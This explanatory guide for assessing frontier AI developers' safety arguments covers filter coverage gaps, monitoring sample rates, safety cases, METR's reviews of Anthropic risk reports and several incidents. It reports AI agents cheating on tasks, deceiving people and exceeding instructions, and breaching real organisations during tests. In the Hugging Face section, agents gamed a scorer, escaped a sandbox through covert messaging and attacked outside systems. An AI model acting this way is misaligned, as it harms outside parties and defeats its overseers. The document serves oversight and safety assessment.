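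### A filter that worked but was switched off

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed a gap of this kind. It first deployed models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 those filters did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate and correct the models' answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many vendors had no screening that could stop even the less capable kind of attacker. Anthropic thinks someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job with one of these vendors. The Next Web gives the fullest account and quotes the report at length.

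The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the record of what the filter would have blocked. A test of the filter during those eleven months could have produced an excellent, accurate score because the filter itself worked. Appendix 3.3 covers this case because it addresses whether mitigations "are or have been" deactivated, as well as whether anyone can get around them.

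Anthropic then had one of its models search everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people deliberately attacked the models. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the deliberate attacks, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

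That is reasonable evidence against large-scale misuse, but an assessor would want more. Reading flagged transcripts shows how many flags were false alarms. To learn how many harmful transcripts the search missed, someone would have to read a random sample of the unflagged ones or plant known harmful ones. The short conversations are also only partly reassuring, because contractors averaged about 2,700 exchanges each and one person could have spread a project over many conversations.

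The assessor can find such a gap while it is open by taking a harmless test phrase that the filter is set to block and sending it through every route to the model, including partners' cloud services, contractor platforms and internal tools. The list of routes should come from network or billing records, because the safety team's list might be incomplete. Anthropic's February report, for example, did not cover the contractor platforms as a source of risk. The assessor can also compare total traffic with the traffic the filter recorded. If a platform has millions of exchanges and no flags, its filter may be off, though the platform may also be safe.

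Coverage is also a question for internal monitoring. For most of what its AI agents do inside the company, Anthropic's monitors read only a sample. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists the sampling rates. The last column below shows the chance that a monitor would read at least one of 20 harmful steps if it sampled each step independently.

| Internal traffic | Share monitored | Chance of reading at least one of 20 steps |
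|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and answers in the most common agent software | All | 100% |
| Potentially damaging actions by common coding agents | 25% | 99.7% |
| Other reasoning and answers with signs of tool use | 5% | 64% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | 4% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, not consistently | 0.4% or less |

After a monitor flags a step, a second stage discards false alarms before researchers review about 50 cases a week by hand. Mowshowitz reports that this stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but that in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems. Adding filters makes it harder for a harmful request to get through, but adding monitoring stages can cause more real problems to be missed, because a warning reaches researchers only if every stage passes it on. For example, if a monitor sampled 25 per cent of single harmful actions,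 recognised 90 per cent of those and passed on 40 per cent of the warnings, researchers would see only 9 per cent of the actions (0.25 × 0.9 × 0.4).

The monitoring did not cover some staff at all, and Anthropic learned of one group of unmonitored agents only because an agent deleted many computing jobs. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which Anthropic published at the end of August, reports that monitoring now covers most other internal use of frontier agents. The company is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker mitigations. An assessor would ask which internal uses are still unmonitored.

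### From a baseline to residual risk

Testers often switch mitigations off to see what a model would do without them. AISI did this in September 2026 when it ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulation where the model could carry out a supply-chain attack by tampering with software that other people rely on. Nobody had asked the model to attack anyone. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version, with OpenAI's cyber filters off, completed such an attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

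These figures are a baseline and don't show how often Astra would complete such an attack in the released product, where filters, monitoring and limits on its tools might stop it. AISI designed the scenario to test whether Astra would attempt the attack, so 29.2 per cent doesn't measure how often it would try during ordinary tasks.

A baseline shows how much the mitigations have to achieve. If OpenAI's mitigations stopped 90 per cent of such attacks by either model, 2.9 per cent of Astra's runs would still succeed, compared with 0.6 per cent for the older model. To make Astra as safe as the older model in this scenario, the mitigations would have to stop about 98 per cent of its attacks. The same mitigations may therefore be adequate for one model but not for the next.

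The assessor also has to check that the effectiveness figure was measured against the same threat. Developers usually build cyber filters to catch users who ask for help with an attack. Here the user had asked for something harmless and the model attacked on its own initiative, so a filter that blocks 98 per cent of malicious requests might stop far fewer of these attacks. To find out, someone would have to rerun the scenario with the mitigations on.

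With a baseline and a matching effectiveness figure, the assessor can estimate residual risk by multiplying them by the expected number of attempts. The estimate should also allow for undiscovered gaps. Anthropic wrote that its discovery on the contractor platforms pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of an undiscovered gap that lets through a tenth of all attempts. That adds 0.5 percentage points (0.05 × 0.1) to the expected share of attempts that get through, which is twice what two independent filters would miss, and further tests of the filters would not reduce it.

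Uncertainty about the attackers can be larger still. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimates that a given well-resourced group has a 1 to 10 per cent chance of trying to develop a novel biological weapon, that an attempt has a 1 to 10 per cent chance of succeeding, and that the resulting weapon has a 5 to 20 per cent chance per decade of being used, on purpose or by accident. For ten such groups, multiplying these estimates gives a risk between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50, a 400-fold range. In the earlier example, the result varied only 20-fold depending on whether the two filters failed together or independently. Mowshowitz thinks several of Anthropic's figures are too low, especially if the groups include large states. An assessor who can't narrow the range can still report how much the mitigations reduce the risk, but not that the remaining risk is small.

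### How long the result will hold

A test measures how well mitigations work on the day of the test. Appendix 3.3 requires developers to consider the probability that mitigations' effectiveness will change, and AISI wants a plan for regular reassessment, since people keep inventing new jailbreaks. If a mitigation had a 5 per cent chance of breaking each month, it would have about a 14 per cent chance of breaking within three months and a 46 per cent chance within a year.

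How long a lapse goes unnoticed matters as much as how often lapses happen. Anthropic's defence against copying had a bug that weakened it in one product for a few days after a launch, while the contractor platforms went without filters for eleven months. Over a year, a single lapse of a few days leaves a mitigation working about 99 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for an eleven-month lapse. An assessor should therefore ask for a record of past lapses and how long each took to notice.

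A mitigation can also become less effective even if nobody changes it. Many monitors read the model's written reasoning, which works only as long as the model writes down what it is doing. If a developer rewards or penalises that reasoning during training, the model may learn to hide things. Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally rewarded or penalised this reasoning in 5.1 per cent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and 2.7 per cent for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It believes this made Mythos Preview substantially harder to monitor. The company had previously thought it had removed almost all such errors, but then found more. An assessor who approved a monitor for one model would need to test it again on the next, even if the monitor's code had not changed.

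### Security of model weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters, account checks or monitoring. Someone who stole the weights of Fable 5 would in effect have Mythos 5 with no filters. Appendix 3.3 of the Code deals only with safety mitigations, and AISI's method leaves out model theft, so assessors have to judge weight security separately. Appendix 4 lists security measures that a developer must adopt to meet a stated security goal, starting with strict control over network access.

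The steps for judging security are much the same as for misuse. Anthropic says its protections are meant to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that combine several previously unknown software flaws. An assessor could find the security adequate against criminals but inadequate against states. Mowshowitz thinks leaving states out is no longer acceptable, because Anthropic now has an unreleased model, more capable than Mythos 5, that would be extremely dangerous in the wrong hands.

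The blog post on the August report lists ten of Anthropic's controls, including two-person approval for access to weights, hardware security keys, a list of approved software and limits on how fast data can leave the network. An assessor should test these controls in combination. For example, if the weights took up 2 terabytes and the limit were 10 megabytes a second, a thief would need about 56 hours to copy them. That is long enough to catch the thief if someone responds to alarms at night and at weekends. Otherwise, a thief who starts at six on Friday evening would finish before staff return on Monday. Anthropic blacked out its caveats about six of the ten controls without saying which six, so only an assessor with the full report could judge how much the caveats matter.

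Anthropic expects protecting model weights to get harder because it keeps adding data centres from suppliers whose security varies, and because attackers are getting better AI tools faster than defenders can improve. Stealing the weights also becomes more attractive as filters, customer checks and defences against copying make it harder to misuse a model through ordinary access. When a developer strengthens its filters, an assessor should therefore check whether its security has kept up.

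### Openly released weights

Some developers publish their models' weights, so that anyone can download and run the models. The developer's filters, monitoring and account checks run on its own servers and don't cover downloaded copies. Refusal training is part of the weights, but users can remove it by training the model further, which is one reason Appendix 3.3 lists fine-tuning attacks among those to test.

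Developers can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering its training data. In October 2026 AISI reported that filtering was effective and selective in openly released models that work with proteins, but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". Someone with the right data may be able to fine-tune the model to teach it what the developer left out.

For an open model, the assessor should measure what it can do after skilled testers, with a budget that matches a real attacker's, have tried to remove its safeguards and restore missing abilities. This result measures the residual risk much more closely than any score for the model as released. The assessment also has to remain valid permanently, because the developer cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. The developer of a closed model can change its filter the same day it discovers a new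 jailbreak.

Open models also limit how long a closed developer's mitigations are useful. AISI found in 2026 that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the 2026 gap persists, attackers may be able to download a model with similar hacking ability only about half a year after a closed developer releases one with filters. Developers of open models can cite the same gap to argue that each release adds little to what is already available, but such comparisons let risk build up from one release to the next.

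## Reaching a verdict on the developer's safety argument

To reach a verdict, an assessor has to know which findings the developer's reasoning depends on. For example, a finding that one product ran without its filter for a month may be decisive if the developer relied on the filter to stop every dangerous request.

Developers can set out this reasoning in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, so a safety case also needs a criterion for acceptable risk. Anthropic's risk reports make the same kind of argument, though a risk report need not have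 the full structure of a safety case.

### A small safety case

Suppose a developer wants to show that members of the public cannot get substantial help with a biological weapon from its model. Its safety case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| **Top claim:** the public cannot get substantial help with a biological weapon from the model | The two supporting claims | There is some other way to get the help, such as stealing the model's weights |
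| **Supporting claim:** the filter stops people from getting this help | Skilled testers attacked it for 400 hours and got nothing useful | Real attackers are more skilled or more patient than the testers |
| **Supporting claim:** every route to the model passes through the filter | The filter blocked a test phrase on every route in the billing records | The records leave out a route, or someone has since turned the filter off |

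A real case would have many more levels. *Safety Cases* (2024) lays out the claims in goal structuring notation, a type of flow chart that shows how they connect. It also recommends breaking the system into smaller parts, such as an AI agent together with the classifier that monitors its outputs. The developer first argues that no part is likely to cause an unacceptable outcome on its own, then that interactions between parts are unlikely to cause one either. For example, a filter might block requests correctly and an accounts team might promptly close every account reported to it, but an attacker can keep trying if the filter's warnings never reach that team.

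The assessor's job is to look for the doubts in the last column and judge how likely they are. Suppose the assessor is 90 per cent confident in each supporting claim, and 95 per cent confident that the two together are enough to establish the top claim. If these doubts are independent:

confidence in the argument = 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

The argument has a 23 per cent chance of failing somewhere, although no single link has more than a 10 per cent chance. Longer arguments do worse:

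| Links that must all hold | 90% confidence in each | 95% in each | 99% in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 86% | 97% |
| 5 | 59% | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 36% | 82% |

Doubts are often related, because the same weak test may support several claims. Without assuming independence, the assessor can say that confidence in the small case lies between 75 and 90 per cent. The lower figure applies if only one doubt can be true at a time, and the upper figure is the confidence in the least certain claim. Unlike another claim the argument depends on, a backup safeguard makes the argument stronger, unless it fails together with the first safeguard.

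A flawed argument can also have a true conclusion. Even if people could get the help, most would never cause a catastrophe with it. Suppose the risk of catastrophe would be 2 per cent if the argument were wrong. The 23 per cent chance that it is wrong then adds about 0.46 percentage points to the risk (0.23 × 0.02), or roughly 1 in 200. An assessor could judge a catastrophe very unlikely and still find that the developer has not shown the risk to be below a limit of 1 in 1,000.

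The assessor therefore has to judge both whether the developer's argument supports its conclusion and whether the conclusion is true. In its sketches of possible safety cases, Anthropic writes that a case should ideally lead to a bound on the probability of catastrophe. An assessor could compare such a bound directly with an acceptance criterion, but most published verdicts so far are in words, not numbers.

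### METR's review of the Claude Opus 4.6 report

METR has published a method for reviewing arguments like these. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, from March 2026, applies the method to Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic argued that there was a "very low but not negligible" risk of the model's autonomous actions contributing significantly to a later catastrophe. It examined eight pathways to such a catastrophe, including poisoning the training data of future models, and made four general claims that bear on all of them.

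METR received the unredacted report, which contained five passages missing from the public version, and a draft of an internal review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions. METR added its own estimate of the model's time horizon and preliminary results from tests it had not released.

METR rated each claim on whether Anthropic explained its evidence clearly, without gaps it could easily have filled (adequacy of information), and whether the reasoning supported the claim (analytical rigour). It then said whether it agreed with the claim, taking into account evidence from elsewhere. The table gives METR's ratings of the two overall conclusions and the four general claims.

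| Anthropic's claim | Analytical rigour | Adequacy of information | METR's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk from Opus 4.6 is very low but not negligible | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| The risk is also low for other models within the report's scope | Significant issues | Not applicable | Mostly agree |
| Anthropic's current training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent goals | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
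| Its alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Significant issues | Sufficient | Uncertain |
| The model's limits make ambitious harm very difficult with safeguards in place | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |

A "significant" issue in this scheme creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim without changing the key conclusion. A "critical" issue is severe enough to make METR significantly disagree with the conclusion. METR found significant issues of rigour in seven of the 15 claims it rated, including those about the pathways, and no critical ones. But METR has to decide whether it agrees with the conclusion before it can call an issue critical, so the absence of critical issues adds little to its statement that it agrees. The scheme also has no rule for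 when several significant issues together amount to a critical one.

METR agreed that the alignment assessment had found no evidence of dangerous goals, but was uncertain whether the assessment would have found them if they existed. Many of the tests used artificial scenarios, and METR expected that models could recognise these as tests. METR did not know how often Opus 4.6 did so or how that changed its behaviour, so it considered the good results not very informative. It also knew of misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. In its own time-horizon tests, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although its set-up and its checks for cheating differed between the two. METR did not regard such behaviour as a strong sign of dangerous goals, but thought it suggested that worse behaviour might have gone undetected.

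The same doubt weakened the arguments about three of the eight pathways: a model quietly underperforming on safety research, poisoning later models' training data, and sabotaging government decisions. For all three, Anthropic relied on the alignment assessment, which might not have been able to detect a model's willingness to do these things.

METR's other major objection concerned the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do on its own. Anthropic's main evidence was a survey in which none of 16 employees believed that better tooling could make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Three had at first called this likely and two had thought it already possible, but all five changed their minds after Anthropic followed up with them. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them, and doubted that such a small survey would reliably detect a worrying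 new ability.

METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It accepted that the model's limits and Anthropic's safeguards would make ambitious harm very difficult, and it rated the reasoning on the other five pathways as sufficient. But METR wrote that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new demonstration of its abilities. That evidence would not have been available before the release. It is also weaker evidence about sabotage than about ordinary misuse, since a model that poisoned a successor's training data might cause no visible harm for months.

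### What METR asked Anthropic to change

Most of METR's recommendations were for evidence that could have proved Anthropic wrong. METR wanted Anthropic to:

- measure how often the model recognises tests and how this affects its behaviour;
- replace the staff survey with more rigorous tests that could set an upper limit on the model's abilities;
- fine-tune models to find out how well they can conceal harmful reasoning; and
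- set aside some alignment tests that nobody may use to improve the model, so that good scores on them would reflect more than practice.

METR also objected that Anthropic never specified how much or what kind of misbehaviour would count as a sign of dangerous goals. Without such a standard, Anthropic could describe almost any result short of disaster as consistent with its claim.

Other recommendations would reduce the risk itself. METR suggested monitoring close to 100 per cent of Claude Code use, instead of 10 per cent, and having several different AI models carry out important reviews so that one model's blind spot would matter less. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. METR also wanted Anthropic to state that its conclusion depends on the assumption that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale with weaker safeguards.

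One exchange shows why an assessor needs to ask about the evidence behind a score. Anthropic had tested how well models could complete a suspicious side task unnoticed. It told METR privately that the test's method had problems and that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

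METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report because Anthropic revised it in response to the first review. Anthropic shared a draft on 11 February, METR sent its initial review on 25 February, and Anthropic supplied a revised report on 3 March. METR then removed two significant issues and six minor ones from its review. One of the significant issues was that Anthropic's central argument about training had mostly covered goals that arise from reinforcement learning, though earlier stages might also produce them. METR published both reviews and recommends the review of the February version, because it covers the report METR originally received.

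The earlier review is probably the better guide to how well Anthropic assesses risk without outside help, while the later one is more useful for judging whether the revised argument holds. Publishing only the later review would have hidden the faults that METR caught. Revising the report also did not make Opus 4.6 any safer, because a developer can answer an objection by explaining a claim more clearly or narrowing it, without changing any safeguards. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of the review.

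### Earlier and later reviews

METR had used almost the same method in its October 2025 *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. At the start, METR asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist" confirming assumptions that METR expected its assessment to depend on. It also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it. During the review, significant issues fell from six to three and minor issues from 17 to nine, partly because Anthropic revised its report.

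Anthropic's safety argument for Opus 4 was stronger than its later ones because the model was less capable. One of its main claims was that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks, especially those that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. METR agreed, and found the evidence as a whole rigorous enough to support the conclusion that the risk was low. By early 2026 Anthropic was relying more on its models' apparent lack of dangerous goals, which is much harder to test.

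METR's October 2025 review for OpenAI was narrower and covered the methodology behind the gpt-oss models. METR had also used a checklist like Anthropic's when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, but in that evaluation it tested the model itself instead of reviewing a full risk argument from OpenAI.

In May 2026 METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and development, where Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research in any field. METR agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it. The evidence included another staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". It also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially, and so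 add to the risk, before automating it fully.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied only on the original report. It agreed because of other evidence that emerged after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field.

| METR's review | Did the developer's argument support its conclusion? | Did METR agree with the conclusion? |
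|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Yes, in total | Yes |
| March 2026, sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Partly, with several weak claims | Yes, with more confidence because of experience since release |
| May 2026, automated research with Opus 4.6 or weaker models | No | Yes, because of other evidence |

The last column shows three endorsements but not the growing gap between Anthropic's evidence and its conclusions. Three reviews of one company, on two different risks, are too few to establish a trend. But a verdict that depends on later experience with a model gives little reason to trust the developer's next argument, which the developer must make before anyone has such experience with the next model.

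### Building a separate argument

For its Frontier Risk Report, METR investigated for itself whether internal agents at the four participating companies could start a rogue deployment, in which agents run without any human's knowledge or permission, rather than starting from a developer's argument. The assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the companies on what it could disclose, and then wrote the public report.

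METR organised its argument around means, motive and opportunity. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the evidence for each:

- **Means** are what the agents were able to do. METR used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' accounts of their own use. It found that agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was cheap to check, but were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary.
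- **Motive** is whether the agents might attempt something harmful. METR collected incidents from public reports, from the companies and from its own tests. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent did something egregious to gain long-term power.
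- **Opportunity** is whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards. METR examined the companies' monitoring and whether models needed to write out their reasoning on hard tasks, and also drew on its embedded pilot at Anthropic. It found that the monitors caught many harmful actions but varied in quality.

A rogue deployment requires all three, so a developer could rule it out by showing that any one of them is missing. For small deployments, METR found all three plausible. But it concluded that agents could not hide a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or keep it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. This conclusion is reassuring only if the company notices something and starts investigating. It also depends mostly on the agents' limited means, and METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within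 months.

The word "plausibly" is too vague to show whether METR thought a small rogue deployment had a 5 or a 50 per cent chance of happening. METR also warned that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. Any company could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the use of its non-public information, and METR left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. METR stood by its conclusions despite these limits.

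### Reviewing an argument or starting afresh

Reviewing a developer's safety argument can be much faster than starting an assessment from scratch. METR took three weeks from receiving Anthropic's February draft to sending its updated review for publication checks. The Frontier Risk Report, which covered four companies, appeared about three months after its assessment window opened. A written argument also helps outsiders hold the developer accountable. If an incident later contradicts one of the argument's claims, they can identify which part failed.

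The disadvantage of starting from the developer's argument is that a reviewer tends to look where the developer already looked. METR noticed some of Anthropic's omissions, such as the chance that AI speeds up research before automating it, but these were close to subjects Anthropic had raised. Anthropic's 2025 report listed leaks that sabotage the developer as a separate pathway, and its 2026 report did not. METR still rated as sufficient the reasoning that the remaining eight pathways were enough to establish low overall risk. That may be right, but a reviewer who starts with a list of eight pathways is less likely to think of others.

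An assessor who starts afresh can also choose which evidence to trust. Anthropic relied heavily on artificial scenarios to show that Opus 4.6 had no dangerous goals. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR gave little weight to benchmarks of models' tendencies or to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour, and more to incidents in real use. METR could also assess a whole company at regular intervals. An assessor who reviewed only one model at release would learn little about an unreleased model that the company's staff were already using.

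But METR could build its own argument only because four companies gave it their best internal models and a wide range of private information. With less access, an assessor's independent argument may be weaker than a careful review of the developer's. It can also have omissions, and someone else would need to review it. In many cases, assessors could get part of the benefit with little effort by writing down, before they read the developer's case, how they think serious harm could happen. They could then start their review with any item the developer had not addressed.

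### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, though OpenAI calls that "an aspirational north star" and doubts that cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. A case written for the start of a run may no longer fit the model halfway through, because new capabilities bring complexity that is hard to foresee.

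The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines for alignment training, containment and monitoring. Under the guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in their tasks, keep models' reasoning hidden from the automated graders, and attack their own containment systems to find gaps. They should also keep tamper-proof records of what agents do, track how often models recognise tests, and set thresholds that would block a run. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and do not cover deployment inside or outside the company.

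Most of these are practices, and a developer could adopt all of them without showing that the remaining risk is acceptable. Tamper-proof records, for example, help investigators after an incident but do little on their own to prevent one. The blocking thresholds are closer to an acceptance criterion, but a developer must still justify where it set them.

The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that, under OpenAI's proposal, several senior leaders would review the safety case for each training run, and any one of them could veto the run even if the others wanted it. The executives responsible for a run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. However, the reviewers all work for the company that wants the model. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure whether the proposal would be enough, but thought it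 would be "miles ahead" of current practice if OpenAI fully implemented it.

By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and from internal use to release. Outsiders will check parts of the underlying argument. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo Research will assess four claims about attempts to subvert safeguards: that training did not encourage them, that strong tests do not bring them out, that models have not made any during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind them. Apollo's verdict on internal use will carry less weight if it finds that models could conceal this reasoning, because finding no attempts would then be much weaker evidence that there had been none.

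OpenAI later proposed extending the idea to the whole industry. The Greek site InfoCom, in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), reports that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models cross each capability threshold. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on how well people can monitor the models. OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures because they come from the company's internal code. An assessor might therefore be unable to tell when a developer was required to present a safety case, and OpenAI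 left open who would enforce the thresholds.

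## Revising a verdict after incidents

METR agreed with two of Anthropic's conclusions about Opus 4.6 partly because people had used the model for some time without any known disaster. An assessor who treats a period without known incidents as evidence in a developer's favour must also treat an incident as evidence against it.

A single incident can change an estimate a great deal. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that a developer's test environment is sound, in which case the chance of AI agents escaping is 1 per cent a year. The assessor allows a 10 per cent chance that the environment is poor and the chance of escape is 20 per cent a year. The overall chance of an escape is then 2.9 per cent a year (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.2). If agents escape within the year, the probability that the environment is poor rises from 10 to about 69 per cent (0.02 ÷ 0.029). The chance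 of another escape in the next year rises to about 14 per cent, unless the developer fixes the cause.

Near misses can change an estimate in the same way. If agents take over an internal system but harm nobody outside the company, the assessor still learns that one layer of protection has failed and that safety now depends on the remaining layers.

An incident can also reveal that a mitigation was never working, as Anthropic found with its biological-weapons filters on the contractor platforms.

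### What a quiet period is worth

The absence of known incidents is good evidence of safety only if someone would have noticed them. If incidents go unnoticed independently of one another:

chance of noticing none = (1 − detection rate)^(number of incidents)

Suppose an assessor initially thinks it equally likely that a system is safe and has caused no incidents or that it is unsafe and has caused four. Nobody has noticed any incidents.

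| Chance of noticing each incident | Chance of noticing none of the four | Probability that the system is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 6% | 6% |
| 10% | 66% | 40% |
| 1% | 96% | 49% |

With good detection, the absence of reported incidents leaves little doubt that the system is safe. If only 10 per cent of incidents are detected, it lowers the probability that the system is unsafe only from 50 to 40 per cent.

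On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that a malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, had run on 15 systems. Anyone who judged Anthropic's test environments by their public record in June would have counted no breaches. An assessor should ask when and how the company first noticed each breach, because if it found them only by searching old records, its live monitoring had missed them.

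Incident counts also depend on how hard a company looks for incidents. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that Meta, too, has said its AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. A developer that reports nothing may have safer systems than these companies, or it may not have looked. An assessor who marked developers down for every incident they disclosed would give them a reason to stop looking.

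### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the controls OpenAI had in place in July 2026 while it was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can turn software flaws into working attacks. Each agent worked in a sandbox (an isolated environment) with no direct internet access. Agents got software from an internal package store, network rules restricted outgoing traffic, and a security tool monitored for unusual activity. OpenAI had switched off its product filters, as testers usually do when they measure capabilities, and had concentrated its monitoring of models' reasoning on internal coding.

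Many agents shared the package store and could use it to contact one another. Flaws in its software also gave them a way to escape. Warnings had been accumulating since May.

| 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed and did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left one another messages in the store during training, and reached the internet through it by 26 May | An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
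| 26 June to 4 July | Gained administrator control of the store, then overloaded it until it failed | After an alert on 27 June, on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 to 7 July | | Found the break-in, rebuilt the store and restarted cyber tests |
| 8 to 13 July | Reached the internet through a new flaw, set up a new message board and broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the attack |
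| 19 to 20 July | Took control of more of OpenAI's own systems | Got an alert, stopped the tests and made the connection with Hugging Face |

By 13 July the agents had run their own code inside Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July, four days before OpenAI realised that its agents might be responsible.

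Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. An assessor should separate the two, because they call for different remedies. On 27 June the security tool worked, and responders traced the activity, including the agents' use of the store as a message board, to the right test; the mistake was letting the test run. After the July outage, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not grasp the message board's significance.

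OpenAI says the monitoring it has since deployed would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be right, but a page alone would not have stopped the agents if staff had reacted as they did in June. OpenAI's new rule addresses this more directly by expecting staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. To test the new system, an assessor would need staged incidents that its designers had not seen, because OpenAI improved its reviews with hindsight. The assessor should also count false alarms, because staff who are often paged for them may start looking for reasons not to pause.

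OpenAI also found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and standing instructions used in ChatGPT. This is reassuring about the product, but the attack came from a research environment without those protections. Assessors should often ask for tests with safeguards off, so they also need to check what contains the model during those tests.

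### Six days on site

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and Redwood Research's chief scientist to investigate, separately from their organisations' pilot assessment of its monitoring. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the three planned to spend two days on site but spent six, over three visits. OpenAI gave them about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board, roughly 1,300 transcripts with the models' raw reasoning, and free use of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

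They found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Many agents had an impossible task, and they looked for a way to fool the program that would score them, hoping to find clues to how it worked in Hugging Face's systems. They wrongly believed the scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating. They could have got full marks by submitting answers they had already worked out by cheating. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but took part anyway.

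OpenAI's figures support this explanation. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Removing impossible tasks from tests would probably help, but models will also encounter impossible tasks in ordinary use.

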